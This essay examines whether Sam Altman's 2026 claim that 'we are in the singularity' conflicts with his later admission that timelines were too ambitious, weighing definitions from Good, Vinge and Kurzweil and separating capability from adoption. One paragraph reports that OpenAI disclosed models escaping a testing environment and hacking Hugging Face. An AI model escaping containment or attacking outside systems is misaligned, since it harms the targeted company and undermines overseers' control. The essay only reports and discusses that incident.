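# Do Sam Altman's July and August 2026 remarks on the singularity and on AI timelines conflict?

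## The two remarks and the terms needed to compare them

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. He made the two remarks in podcast interviews released in the summer of 2026. In the 25 July episode of Relentless, he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." On David Senra's podcast of 23 August, he said that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines", and gave the economy's inertia as the reason. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the July remark, and The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* reported the August one.

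The singularity is, roughly, a period in which AI drives technical progress so fast that people can no longer predict it or keep up with it. Anyone who thinks it has started presumably thinks that things are moving very fast, but saying that the whole industry was too ambitious on timelines means that things are moving more slowly than the industry expected. The remarks therefore look inconsistent unless they are about different things.

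Commentators disagreed about what the July remark meant. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took Altman to be claiming that AI can now improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez described the threshold for the singularity as AI that surpasses humans. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the singularity had not arrived, because it would require an AI that could set its own goals and sustain itself.

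### Four versions of the singularity

The oldest version comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could then design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He also thought that if engineers could build a machine with average human abilities, doubling the budget would probably get them an ultraintelligent one.

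The weak point is the word "again". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treats Good's argument as a question about how much new ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 points better on some scale, and each later gain is r times the one before, for some fixed r. With r = 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and their total never exceeds 20. With r = 1, ability rises by a steady 10 points per generation. An explosion requires r above 1, or generations that get ever shorter.

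To confirm Good's version, an observer would have to see a machine outdo the best people at every kind of intellectual work and then design a more capable successor. The definition doesn't require anyone to buy the machine.

Good's loop is now called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each generation speeds up work on the next. The loop is called full when it needs no human research. It can also be partial, to varying degrees, and a programmer who uses a chatbot to fix the code that trains the next chatbot is already taking part in a partial loop. People in the field also use the term "takeoff", which Fortune (2025) explained as the moment AI begins to self-improve. They still disagree about whether it will be slow or fast.

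Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, cared more about what people could foresee. Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that once something smarter than humans drives progress, progress will be much faster and will probably include creating still smarter things. He called this "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He described four ways it could happen: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected it to happen faster than any earlier technical revolution, and speculated about what might follow within a day or two.

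Under Vinge's version, an observer should see forecasts fail because events outrun them. Vinge also expected earlier warning signs. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs until the old predictions of technological unemployment came true, and radical ideas would spread faster. He thought the lag in their spread had already shrunk from decades to about eighteen months. His version is awkward for Altman because, if changes in work come before the singularity, an economy that barely moves is evidence that it has not started. The forecasting failure that Altman admitted in August was also the opposite of the one Vinge expected, since the old model, in which people go on buying from the same company, held up better than the new one. Vinge thought that great technical progress without superhuman intelligence would bring "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", and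 he did not count that as the singularity.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil put dates on the idea. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described a future period in which technological change is so fast and its effects so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expected computers to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, meaning that a judge could not tell a machine's written answers from a person's. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he kept to 2029 for that milestone and to about 2045 for the singularity, by which he means the merging of human brains with AI and a millions-fold expansion of intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, much of the 2045 date rests on extrapolating the price of hardware, which suggests that a thousand dollars should buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second by the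 early 2030s. The rest is a guess at how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society on a large scale.

Kurzweil's version is the easiest to check because it has dates and a physical sign. He predicts that AI will pass a strict Turing test by 2029 and that people will connect their brains to the cloud in the 2030s. He dates the singularity itself to 2045, so by his standard Altman spoke about nineteen years early. But Kurzweil also wrote in 2005 that humanity was already in the early stages of the transition, which gives Altman's remark some support.

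Quiroz-Gutierrez somewhat overstates the difference in contrasting Kurzweil's "unmistakable break" with Altman's gradual change. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that growth rates would stay finite and that there would be no mathematical discontinuity; the change would only look like a rupture to people who had not enhanced their brains. Altman describes much the same curve, but he applies the word "singularity" to the period people are living through now, while Kurzweil reserves it for the far end.

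Altman (2025) gave his own version in *The Gentle Singularity*, published that June: "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, from which nothing can escape, so the image suggests a process that nobody can reverse but that is not finished. Altman added that robots did not yet walk the streets and people still died of disease. The singularity, he wrote, "happens bit by bit", along a smooth curve that looks vertical looking forward and flat looking back. He described several loops that drive this progress: researchers use AI to speed up AI research, revenue pays for more data centres, and robots may one day build more robots. He called the research loop "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", and distinguished it from an AI system that rewrites its own code without help. The essay also makes a few predictions for specific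 years, including 2026 and 2027.

This version is hard to confirm. If it is right, the curve should keep steepening, AI tools should keep helping to build better AI, and people should keep getting used to things that amazed them a year earlier. But a smooth curve has no threshold at which "we are in the singularity" becomes true, so someone could have said it in 2015. Evidence that progress is flattening, or that AI tools do little for AI research, would count against Altman. Normal daily life would not, because his description includes it.

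The essay also discusses how people will adopt the technology. McKay, in *Sam Altman says the Singularity is Here, and it's Disappointingly Boring*, summed it up as "revolutionary technology meeting evolutionary adoption". That summary fits the passages in which Altman expected many people to go on living much as before, but not the one in which he predicted that people would "assimilate new tools quickly", citing the change in jobs after the industrial revolution as precedent. This prediction contrasts with his August remark about inertia and makes it harder to argue that he expected slow adoption all along.

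Jack Clark, a co-founder of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has also spoken of the singularity in the present tense, as Altman did. In October 2026 he told an audience at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that it had begun. In the speech, printed in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he defined it as AI speeding up science and technology so much that humans find it hard to keep up. He quoted Vinge's line about discarding our models, but he seems to have used a weaker definition, since he went on to tell the economists present what to expect in the coming years. His main evidence was AI's work in mathematics, biology and laboratory robotics.

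### Capability, adoption and "timelines"

Capability means what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that. Adoption means people and firms using a system and changing how they work because of it. This is a stricter standard than the one Kurzweil used in 2005, when he counted a technology as having reached mass adoption once a quarter of the population in advanced countries used it. A product can pass that mark while most offices run as they did before. Altman himself has Codex, OpenAI's agent, but told Senra that he still works through his inbox by hand.

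A timeline is a forecast of when something will happen, and it is neither true nor false until somebody names the something. In talk about AI there are at least four candidates:

1. When a capability arrives. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, reported a forecast of this kind.
2. When AI automates AI research. Altman raised the prospect in 2025 of doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month, though he gave no date for it.
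3. When businesses reorganise around AI. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, one of the topics is when AI will mostly run entire divisions of companies.
4. When output and jobs change. Altman's 2025 essay has whole classes of jobs disappearing while the world gets richer very quickly.

These dates affect one another but need not move together. If AI automates AI research, new capabilities should come sooner. A business can reorganise around a system only once the system works, and even then its contracts, its habits or the lack of a decent product can easily prevent it. So an AI laboratory could in principle automate its own research in a year when the average insurance company changed nothing.

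In August, Altman seems to have been referring to the reorganisation of businesses. Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* reports that he had expected much more disruption soon after GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in 2023, with the software business "up for grabs right away". But his widely quoted sentence mentions "timelines" without specifying which, and applies to "all" of us. The Next Web noted that he did not say how far off the timelines were, or which of OpenAI's own forecasts he now considered wrong.

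### What would count as a conflict

Two remarks contradict each other only if they give incompatible values for the same quantity. For example, "AI will outdo the best mathematicians by 2027" contradicts "AI will not outdo the best mathematicians before 2030", but not "most accountants will work in 2035 as they do today", though that pair may sound odd together.

Two remarks are in tension if one makes the other much less likely, that is, if P(B | A), the probability of B given A, is well below P(B). Suppose an economist thinks there is a 60 percent chance that firms will change slowly over the next five years. If learning that the singularity had begun would lower her estimate to 20 percent, then Altman's remarks are in serious tension for her. If it would lower her estimate only to 55 percent, there is hardly any tension.

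Her answer should depend on which singularity she means. Designing a product that people will switch to is an intellectual activity, so Good's ultraintelligent machine would do it better than any human designer. Altman told Senra that AI has not had its iPhone moment, and that this is "mostly a product failure". Such a failure would be hard to explain if Good's machine already existed, but it is easy to explain if the singularity is gradual.

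The pair of remarks has two main readings. On the two-clocks reading, the July remark is about capability and the August remark is about adoption, so both can be true. If so, Altman's forecasts of what AI will be able to do should have stayed about the same after August, while his forecasts for businesses and jobs should have moved later. On the walkback reading, in August Altman retracted earlier claims about how fast AI would change the world. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Admits It’s Going to Take a Long Time* took this view and described him as "backtracking", although it also traced the idea of a slow transition to his 2025 essay. The walkback reading holds only if he did make such claims, with dates earlier than the ones he would give now.

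The readings overlap more than their names suggest. Altman told Senra he had been wrong about a few things, and he could retract a forecast about software companies without changing his forecasts about software. The two-clocks reading would be hard to defend if he had predicted that a new capability would transform ordinary work as soon as it arrived, since that would tie both clocks to one date, and so would the walkback reading if he had been saying since 2023 that the economy would change slowly.

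## What Altman said in the two interviews

The singularity remark was a small part of a long conversation about startups. Ti Morse, the host of Relentless, mostly interviews founders of hardware companies about making drones, nuclear reactors or electric boats. The episode, *Sam Altman* (Morse, 2026), is subtitled "How to Start a Startup" and runs just under 70 minutes. The passage on the singularity starts about 16 minutes and 46 seconds in, according to a Turkish news report, *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi* (Küstür, 2026).

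English-language reporters quoted only a few sentences of it. *奥特曼马斯克豪言*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), translates more, and the extra sentences show that Altman was explaining what motivates him. He says that OpenAI's present work is the most interesting and important thing he can imagine, that the singularity is here, and that he has been waiting for it all his life. He adds that the biggest difference from ten years ago is that people are now really in it.

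Altman was explaining why he likes his work, and the quoted sentences contain no definition, date or measurement. He compares the present with his own past. Zahn quoted him as saying that this is the moment he and his colleagues used to discuss "at the lunch table in a very not-serious way". Küstür adds that even people around OpenAI then treated the singularity as an unlikely thought experiment. The comparison shows how far expectations at OpenAI have moved in ten years, but it shows much less about where AI stands now, because many systems that fall well short of Good's ultraintelligent machine would have amazed an engineer in 2016.

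He then said that he thinks it is "going to be incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". He described the singularity as present but its benefits as still to come, so even in July he wasn't claiming that AI had already transformed most people's lives. Quiroz-Gutierrez also quoted him as saying that, for the first time in more than a decade, he had thought about "what is the next thing", which suggests he believes his company has nearly achieved its original goal.

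In the same answer, Altman also said "This is the moment", which fits awkwardly with a gradual singularity because a smooth curve has no special moment. Küstür nevertheless takes him to mean a gradual process, and 华尔街见闻 lists gradual progress among the points he made this time. But the same list says that scientists have become two to three times as productive, which Altman had already written in *The Gentle Singularity* in 2025, so some of the list may come from that essay. If he did mean a gradual process, "moment" has to mean something like "era". He isn't consistent about the tense either. Sanders (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that by December he was saying humanity was "on the eve of the singularity".

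He also told Morse that he expected most jobs to adapt better than people fear, according to The VC Corner's *Sam Altman Says We're Already Living Inside the Singularity*, a newsletter summary of the whole talk. He made an exception for mathematics, where a model had solved a decades-old open problem in days and the field could not absorb the new capability as fast as it arrived. So a month before he spoke to Senra, he was already separating what AI can do from how quickly people adopt it.

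The newsletter is less reliable on numbers. According to its subtitle, a two-week-old startup has done a year's worth of work. According to its introduction, a ten-week-old startup can out-build a company that took a decade to get to the same point. Near the end, the newsletter describes the older company as both a year old and dating from 2015. Altman may have said one of these things, but probably not all of them. He does seem to think that new companies can now build products much faster than before. That claim is about AI in use, so the July interview wasn't only about capability.

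Altman also told Morse that Google should have pushed OpenAI aside by 2019, and he partly blamed groupthink in large companies for its failure to do so. On this account, slow incumbents leave an opening for startups. In August he talked about customers being slow to change, which protects incumbents. Both can be true. A startup might build a better accounting program in ten weeks, but most accountants might still renew their old licences.

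### Whether he claimed that AI can improve itself

Zahn, writing for ABC News, read the remark to mean that AI can now improve itself, but none of the sentences he quotes mentions self-improvement. Neither do those in Quiroz-Gutierrez's report or the longer Chinese translation. Zahn seems to have taken the idea from a common definition of "singularity". Coleman (2026), in *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, did much the same when she described Altman's singularity as the point at which people can't keep up with how quickly AI improves itself.

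The guess has some basis, since Altman has written about self-improvement before. But in 2025 he called the self-improvement loop only "larval". Hoque explains in *Frankenstein has left the laboratory, says the man selling Frankensteins* that the word matters because people still set the goals, supply the tools and computing power, judge the results and authorise the changes, and the improvement would stop if they did.

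The August interview later gave Zahn some support. In 虎嗅网's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026), a set of extracts on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, Altman compares the present with 2015. He says OpenAI has built something that most people back then would have considered very close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. According to the extract, AI can now also do research on itself and improve itself, but this part is an editor's summary and doesn't specify how much of the work people still do.

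The difference matters for interpreting Altman's August remarks, because the product failure he described would be as hard to explain for an AI that improves itself unaided as for Good's machine. His quoted words in July don't commit him to such an AI.

### The steps of the August answer

Senra's interview ran for more than an hour. English-language outlets quoted the sentence about timelines, usually with the two or three sentences before it. 新浪网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a long Chinese translation on the portal Sina, also includes the questions, which show what led Altman to that remark.

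Senra began with Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, which makes software for online shops. Altman praised Lütke at length and said that he is usually six to eight months ahead of other chief executives. Senra then brought up Lütke's forecast that 2026 would be the year every business was up for grabs. Lütke had said that somebody was going to build a Shopify designed around AI from the start, and that he intended to be that person. The Next Web quoted Altman as saying of the 2026 date, "I might disagree with him a little bit there."

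Senra asked whether every industry would be up for grabs in the longer run. Altman said not literally every one. He said some businesses that have almost nothing to do with AI might become more valuable, because people will want sport and human company, but he thought many software businesses were up for grabs. When Senra asked why, Altman talked about 2023.

Altman was answering a question about software companies when he admitted that GPT-4 had not brought the quick disruption he expected. By disruption he meant something fairly specific, that existing software companies would lose their customers to new ones.

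His explanation was inertia. People keep doing what they were doing, buy from the same company and want to use their tools in the same way. He called this a good thing in many ways, because it would make the transition "smoother and slower", and was grateful for it. He then said the sentence that the headlines used, which begins, in Gizmodo's transcription, "But I think it means we've all been too ambitious on timelines". Here "it" refers to the inertia.

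Gizmodo's quotation trails off there, but both Chinese versions continue. According to 新浪网, Altman next says that AI is among the most incredible technologies people have ever invented, but that society and the economy will adapt to it more slowly. 虎嗅网 uses nearly the same sentence as the heading of its first extract. Neither translation is strictly word for word, but they agree on this point. Unlike the sentence most people read, this one names a quantity, the speed at which society and the economy adapt. It is the best evidence in Altman's own words for the two-clocks reading, and most English-speaking readers didn't see it.

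### Habit, or a product that wasn't good enough?

Altman's explanation, economic inertia, works for 2023 only if people kept their old habits and suppliers when something better existed. He doesn't argue in the quoted passages that something better did exist then. GPT-4 could write computer code and answer questions, but it also made things up, so a company that declined to run its payroll on it was arguably making a sound decision. If so, the limits of the technology caused part of the delay, and Altman had been too optimistic about capability as well.

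His examples have the same difficulty. He told Senra that he used to pass a Blockbuster video-rental store on his way to school. People kept going there after Netflix had started to send DVDs by post, and he took this as a sign that changing people's behaviour is "much harder than the tech nerds realize". Habit was surely part of the reason, but a DVD in the post takes a day or more to arrive, so somebody who wanted to watch a film that evening had a good reason to drive to the store. Blockbuster, once a large chain, filed for bankruptcy in 2010, roughly a dozen years after Netflix began renting out DVDs. Altman doesn't dwell on this in the quoted passages, but it means the analogy suggests a long delay followed by a large change.

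Altman gave his own email habits as an example. According to The AI Corner, a newsletter that quotes him at length, he said that he has used computers the same way for 20 years and that nothing else about him feels so "psychologically inconsistent". He copies and pastes between messaging apps and looks through his inbox for the message that will be least painful to open, though Codex could do much of this faster. He told Senra that he would never say he likes working the old way, but that he still does it "by revealed preference", an economist's term for judging what people want by what they choose. In the 新浪网 translation, he adds that his behaviour makes no sense unless he secretly enjoys it or gets some satisfaction from it.

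Price and ignorance can't explain why Altman reads his own email instead of having Codex do it, because he doesn't have to pay for Codex and he knows what it can do. He also has a strong commercial reason to be seen using it. But how one man handles his email is weak evidence about an economy, and a chief executive may have reasons to read his own mail that most office workers don't have.

Senra asked what would make him use his own product more. Altman said he didn't know. He thought the change was happening gradually, and that perhaps this was already the answer, because people change ingrained habits only bit by bit. But he also said that OpenAI needed better products, and he compared AI to the technology that preceded the iPhone. Around 2003 or 2004 he had a Palm Treo, an early smartphone. He said most of the technology for the iPhone existed by then, and mainly the product idea was missing.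 He said AI is at the same stage: "We have all of the technological pieces". He called the delay mostly a product failure.

But by his own account, the Treo also lacked multi-touch, the ability of a screen to follow several fingers at once. Multi-touch is a technology, so the comparison doesn't fully support his point. Someone with a Treo in 2004 could have said that all the pieces were there and been wrong about an important one.

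Inertia and product failure also lead to different forecasts. If habit is the main obstacle, adoption should be slow whatever OpenAI releases, and the timelines should move back by years. If the main obstacle is a missing product, adoption could speed up sharply in the month somebody releases it. If both contribute, the right product would immediately remove only part of the delay. Altman didn't say how much of the delay he attributes to each, so it's hard to say how much slower he now expects the transition to be.

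He mentioned another obstacle, which is partly about capability and partly about adoption. He said the latest models are already quite smart, and he now feels more limited by "the amount of useful context AI has on me". He can't read every post on OpenAI's internal Slack or every customer's story about ChatGPT, and he would like an agent that reads them all and advises him on big decisions. Such an agent depends on adoption because a person or company has to hand over its data. But access to data also affects capability, because an assistant that lacks the relevant facts gives worse advice, however well its model does in tests.

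### Who "we've all" covers

Several outlets took Altman's "we" to mean the AI industry. The Next Web wrote that the industry had been too ambitious. In *Sam Altman on AI Transformation*, the trade site it-daily reported that he admitted the AI industry had overestimated the speed of social and economic change. It also wrote that the transition lagged behind the tech corporations' original forecasts. Gizmodo took "we" to mean a looser group, Altman and his fellow "true believers".

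By "we", Altman probably meant people in technology, inside and outside the AI laboratories, who expected AI to upend businesses quickly. Lütke, whose forecast started the exchange, runs a company that buys and uses AI. The mistake Altman admitted was a belief about software startups, which he said he had been trying to understand for a long time. A minute or so later he was talking about "tech nerds".

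He may also have had his competitors in mind. Windows Central reported that elsewhere in the interview he complained about people who build AI and say that half of all jobs will disappear in the next year. Anyone who thinks the economy changes slowly has reason to find that forecast too ambitious. If he did mean his competitors, then by "we've all" he was partly admitting his own error and partly saying, politely, that others were more wrong.

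The meaning of "we" affects how much he took back. If it means the laboratories, a reader could take the remark as a judgement on everything they forecast, including when AI will surpass people. The remark covers fewer forecasts if "we" means people who predicted business disruption. Saying "all" also spreads the blame quite widely and lets him admit an error without saying which of his own statements he would now change.

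### What he said about AI itself in August

The reports quote nothing from the August interview that suggests Altman had become less confident about capability. According to The Next Web, he said that the smartest people in the world are about as smart as the smartest models, and that this is about to flip. 虎嗅网 has a slightly different version, in which the best models have not yet caught up with the best people but are about to. Neither report explains what "smart" means, and an AI system may do mathematics better than every mathematician but office work worse than most secretaries.

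He also expected safety to get harder. He said OpenAI would have to decide when to delay development and had already slowed work on a model called Astra, which suggests he didn't think AI was progressing too slowly. According to 虎嗅网, he said AI is already making a difference in mathematics and could go on to discover new physics and cure diseases. He thought this might be more important than automating other tasks.

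The interview included one forecast about capability that came true much later than predicted. In the 1940s, the information theorist Claude Shannon and the computing pioneer Alan Turing met regularly for coffee at Bell Labs, and they thought machines would be thinking within about 15 years. The AI Corner attributes the story to Altman, while 虎嗅网 attributes it to Senra. The AI Corner groups it with Lütke's forecast and Altman's own error over GPT-4 as cases of being right about what would happen but wrong about when. But Shannon and Turing were wrong about when the machines would exist, whereas Lütke and Altman were forecasting what businesses would do once they had them.

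One of Altman's economic forecasts in the interview was more optimistic about speed. He said that "we are about to see the greatest boom" in new small businesses that people have ever seen, because AI makes them so much easier to start. He didn't give a date, but "about to" means soon. He seems to expect established firms and their customers to change slowly while new firms multiply. That is possible, but new firms need customers, and if people really do keep buying from the same company, many of the new firms will struggle.

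Altman rejected the date in Lütke's forecast but gave none of his own, and he did not withdraw any of OpenAI's forecasts by name. He now expects an ordinary insurance company to reorganise around AI later than he used to think, but he did not say when.

### Objections to the July remark

Journalists and experts reacted to the July remark partly in light of other news. A few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had just declared that the singularity had arrived. He was replying to a post about recent advances in AI, which 华尔街见闻 reproduces as a dated list that includes several results in mathematics. Most of the evidence for the singularity that circulated that week came from other people, and Altman's answer included none of it.

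Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the breach didn't meet his definition, which requires an AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. The models were still trying to complete a task that people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

Altman could reply that he doesn't use "singularity" to mean a loss of control. He told Senra that he wants people "deeply in control of the future", and he could hardly look forward to a singularity that required them to lose that control. The reply works, but many people find the idea of a singularity important precisely because it involves machines that nobody can stop. Altman's listeners may not notice that he has dropped that part of the idea. Quiroz-Gutierrez observed that, on Altman's version, each new thing AI can do could count as another sign that the transformation has arrived.

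Robert Szczerba, a technology executive who wrote about the remark for Forbes, conceded more to Altman. In the passages Coleman quotes, Szczerba says that AI is advancing unusually fast and that Altman may be right about a gentler singularity in which AI steadily reshapes work and research. But he sees no evidence of a runaway cycle beyond human control, and he denies that "we've passed a point of no return".

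Altman can accept the part about the runaway cycle, since nothing he said in July implies one. The last part is harder for him to accept, because in 2025 he wrote that humanity was past the event horizon, which is a point of no return. He might answer that he meant this economically, in that too many companies and governments now depend on AI for anyone to turn back. That would be a claim about adoption, and it would be slightly at odds with an economy in which people keep doing the same things they have always done.

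The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) raised a more technical objection. Its experts answered no, because AI can't yet learn "on the run" or make itself smarter. Unlike a person, who can remember a mistake the next day, a language model mostly stays as it is until its developers train a new one. Altman can't answer this objection by redefining "singularity", because his version also requires AI to help make better AI. His best reply is probably that the improvement happens between models, as researchers use one model to build a smarter one. Whether that counts as AI making *itself* smarter depends on how much of the work the researchers still do. The answer could change from year to year and requires measurements that neither Altman nor his critics offered in July.

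Other heads of technology companies also disagreed about the word. Coleman reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in May that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity", while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up". Hassabis and Altman may not disagree much on the facts, since being in the foothills arguably means the singularity has begun. Huang's scepticism about the term is a bit more interesting than an outsider's would be, because his company sells the chips on which most AI runs and he therefore has no commercial reason to play down what AI can do.

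### Whether August was a retreat

Gizmodo described the August remark as backtracking. Its writer argued that technology companies had said for years that AI would change almost everything very quickly, and that Altman was now dropping that story amid high costs for customers and protests against data centres. Windows Central went further and wrote that Altman was having doubts about the impact of large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.

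Windows Central's version doesn't fit the quotations in its own article. Altman said he had been wrong about "the speed", but he didn't say the eventual impact would be smaller, and he spoke of a big transition still ahead. Gizmodo's version is harder to dismiss. If "backtracking" means that Altman no longer expects the fast disruption he expected in 2023, he said so himself.

Altman's best reply to the charge of inconsistency is that he already thought adoption was slow when he told Morse in July that the singularity was here. Fortune (2026), citing The New York Times, reported in March that he had told an industry conference that AI was meeting more resistance to its "diffusion" and "absorption" into the culture and economy than he had expected. Given what was possible, he said, it felt "sort of surprisingly slow". That was more than four months before the Relentless episode, so he can't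 have been taking back the July remark when he repeated the point to Senra in August. He had held both views since at least March, though they could still be inconsistent, since people can hold inconsistent views for years.

Altman's attitude changed between March and August. In March, according to Fortune, he was disappointed and complained about the resistance. In August he made the same observation but was grateful for the inertia and presented it as good news. This change gives some support to Gizmodo's other charge, that the August remark was a "camouflaged sales pitch". On this view, a slow transition is a comforting thing to promise people who are afraid of AI.

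Altman's interests make it hard to take either remark at face value. OpenAI filed confidentially in June to sell shares to the public, and The Next Web reported that the company's finance chief expected the sale in 2027 or sooner. OpenAI benefits if investors believe that the singularity has begun, or if they blame slow sales on customers' habits rather than on the quality of the models. But Altman also admitted that the industry has failed to make a good enough product. That admission probably deserves more weight than his other remarks, because OpenAI is among the companies that failed and a salesman would not be eager to say so.

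Laid side by side, the remarks differ in more than their subject:

| | July, Relentless | August, David Senra |
|---|---|---|
| Question he was answering | What motivates him | Why many software businesses are up for grabs |
| Subject | The period in which people are now living | Forecasts by "we all", probably people in technology who expected quick disruption |
| Tense | Present for the singularity, future for its benefits | Past for the forecasts, future for a slower transition |
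| Quantity | None named; by implication, how far AI has come in ten years | How fast society and the economy adapt to AI |
| Evidence offered | The lunch-table conversations of a decade ago | The disruption that did not follow GPT-4, Blockbuster's customers, his own email habits |

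## Altman's forecasts from 2023 to December 2026

Altman told Senra that he had expected GPT-4 to upset the software business quickly, but he was recalling a belief from three years earlier, and his public statements in 2023 were vaguer. That May, he and his OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that within ten years AI systems might outdo experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. In July he told The Atlantic that jobs were "definitely going to go away, full stop", but he didn't say when. A reader of both statements would have expected large changes eventually, but not that software companies would soon start losing customers.

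### AGI that would "matter much less"

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, Altman said that AGI might be fairly close, but that it would change the world and jobs "much less than we all think". According to VentureBeat's *In Davos, Sam Altman softens tone on AGI*, he also expected the world to "freak out for two weeks" before people went back to what they were doing. CNBC Africa, in *Tech execs say a type of AI that can outdo humans*, took him to mean that fears of drastic disruption were overblown. He was separating the arrival of AGI from its effects more than two and a half years before he spoke to Senra, and was already using "we all" for the people who expected too much.

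That December he went further and guessed that AGI would come "sooner than most people in the world think and it matter much less". This seems to express the two-clocks reading, but Altman may instead have begun to use "AGI" for weaker systems, as the title of The Verge's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* suggests. If so, AGI would come sooner and matter less by definition, regardless of people's habits. A clear statement of the two-clocks reading would have to describe a powerful system that people leave unused.

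Between those two appearances, at a Stanford talk in May 2024, Altman was asked about the dangers of AGI. He said he worried about the subtle ones, particularly whether society could adapt quickly enough (Stanford eCorner, *The Subtle Dangers of AGI*, 2024). He treated slow adaptation as a danger then, but in August 2026 he was grateful for it. Both attitudes can make sense. Slow adoption gives everybody more time if AI changes a business only when that business adopts it, but it hurts the business if a competitor or a criminal adopts AI first.

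### Agents and the companies that would use them

Altman's January 2025 essay, *Reflections*, contains the forecast that is hardest to reconcile with the two-clocks reading. He wrote that in 2025 the first AI agents, systems that independently carry out long tasks on a computer, may "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". This forecast puts a capability and its effect on businesses in the same year. He wrote "may", so he wasn't promising either. But if the effect on companies was forecast too early, he had a specific claim to retract in August 2026.

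A month later, in *Three Observations*, he wrote that the world would not change all at once and that people in 2025 would mostly spend their time as they had in 2024. He was right about that. The two essays don't strictly contradict each other, since a company's output could change a good deal before most people noticed any difference in their daily lives, but they give quite different impressions of 2025.

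In *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), an on-stage interview with the head of the payments company Stripe, Altman said that from late 2025 the models "got really good, especially for coding". For other work at a computer, he put Codex at "maybe like 10% of the way there". So the agents joined the workforce roughly on time, but mainly in programming.

He also told Collison that people would be surprised by how much of their drudgery an AI could do while they sat back and watched. He said that trying to work that way had given him "much more enjoyment of work", and that he had built himself a messaging app because he felt he was drowning in messages. About four months later he told Senra that he was still copying and pasting between messaging apps. Altman went back to the old method after trying a better one and liking it, which is better evidence of inertia than the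 email example alone.

### What he told Cleo Abram

Altman had also used the word "inertia" a year before August 2026, in an interview with the video journalist Cleo Abram, transcribed in the Singju Post's *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What's Next* (2025). Abram asked who would get hurt if AI brought an industrial revolution ten times faster than the original. Altman said he didn't expect the transition to go as fast as some of his colleagues did, because "society has a lot of inertia" and people change their way of living "surprisingly slowly".

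That answer is strong evidence that he didn't come up with slow adoption only when he needed an excuse. But earlier in the same interview he gave a different explanation for why GPT-4 hadn't had the expected effects. He said that someone who saw its exam results on launch day might have predicted large effects on jobs, which "haven't yet come true" because the models' strengths didn't cover "a lot of other things that we need people to do". This explanation is about capability, since GPT-4 could pass the bar exam but couldn't do most of what a lawyer does. He suspected that the same thing would happen with GPT-5.

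In 2025, Altman blamed slow change in the past on the limits of the models and expected inertia to slow change in the future. In 2026, he blamed inertia for the past slowness as well. The 2025 explanation seems better for 2023, and it is less favorable to a company that sells models.

Abram also asked Altman a question from Collison about which year a general-purpose model would make a significant scientific discovery. Altman bet that by late 2027 most people would agree that one had. He based this on the length of the tasks that models could do. A year before, they could solve school competition problems that take a professional mathematician seconds or minutes. They had since reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where each problem takes about an hour and a half. A significant new theorem might take a top mathematician a thousand hours, and Altman thought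 more scaling would get the models there.

According to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe moving fluids, by September 2026. Altman had not expected such a theorem so soon. The result also fulfils his forecast in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". It doesn't settle the bet with Collison, who had excluded mathematics from his question.

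Mathematics may be a poor guide to the other sciences. Altman told Abram that much of science needs new instruments and experiments, and that "the real world is slow and messy". That work would delay a cure for a disease even if the model were brilliant and every doctor were eager to use it. The two-clocks reading does not obviously account for this delay.

### Jobs

Altman has changed his tone about jobs several times without giving a date. After his blunt remark in 2023 and his soothing one at Davos, he told Abram that some classes of jobs would "totally go away". She had asked about other AI leaders' forecast that half of entry-level office jobs would disappear within five years, and he neither accepted nor rejected the number. He thought a 22-year-old graduate would be "the luckiest kid in all of history", and worried more about the 62-year-old who doesn't want to retrain.

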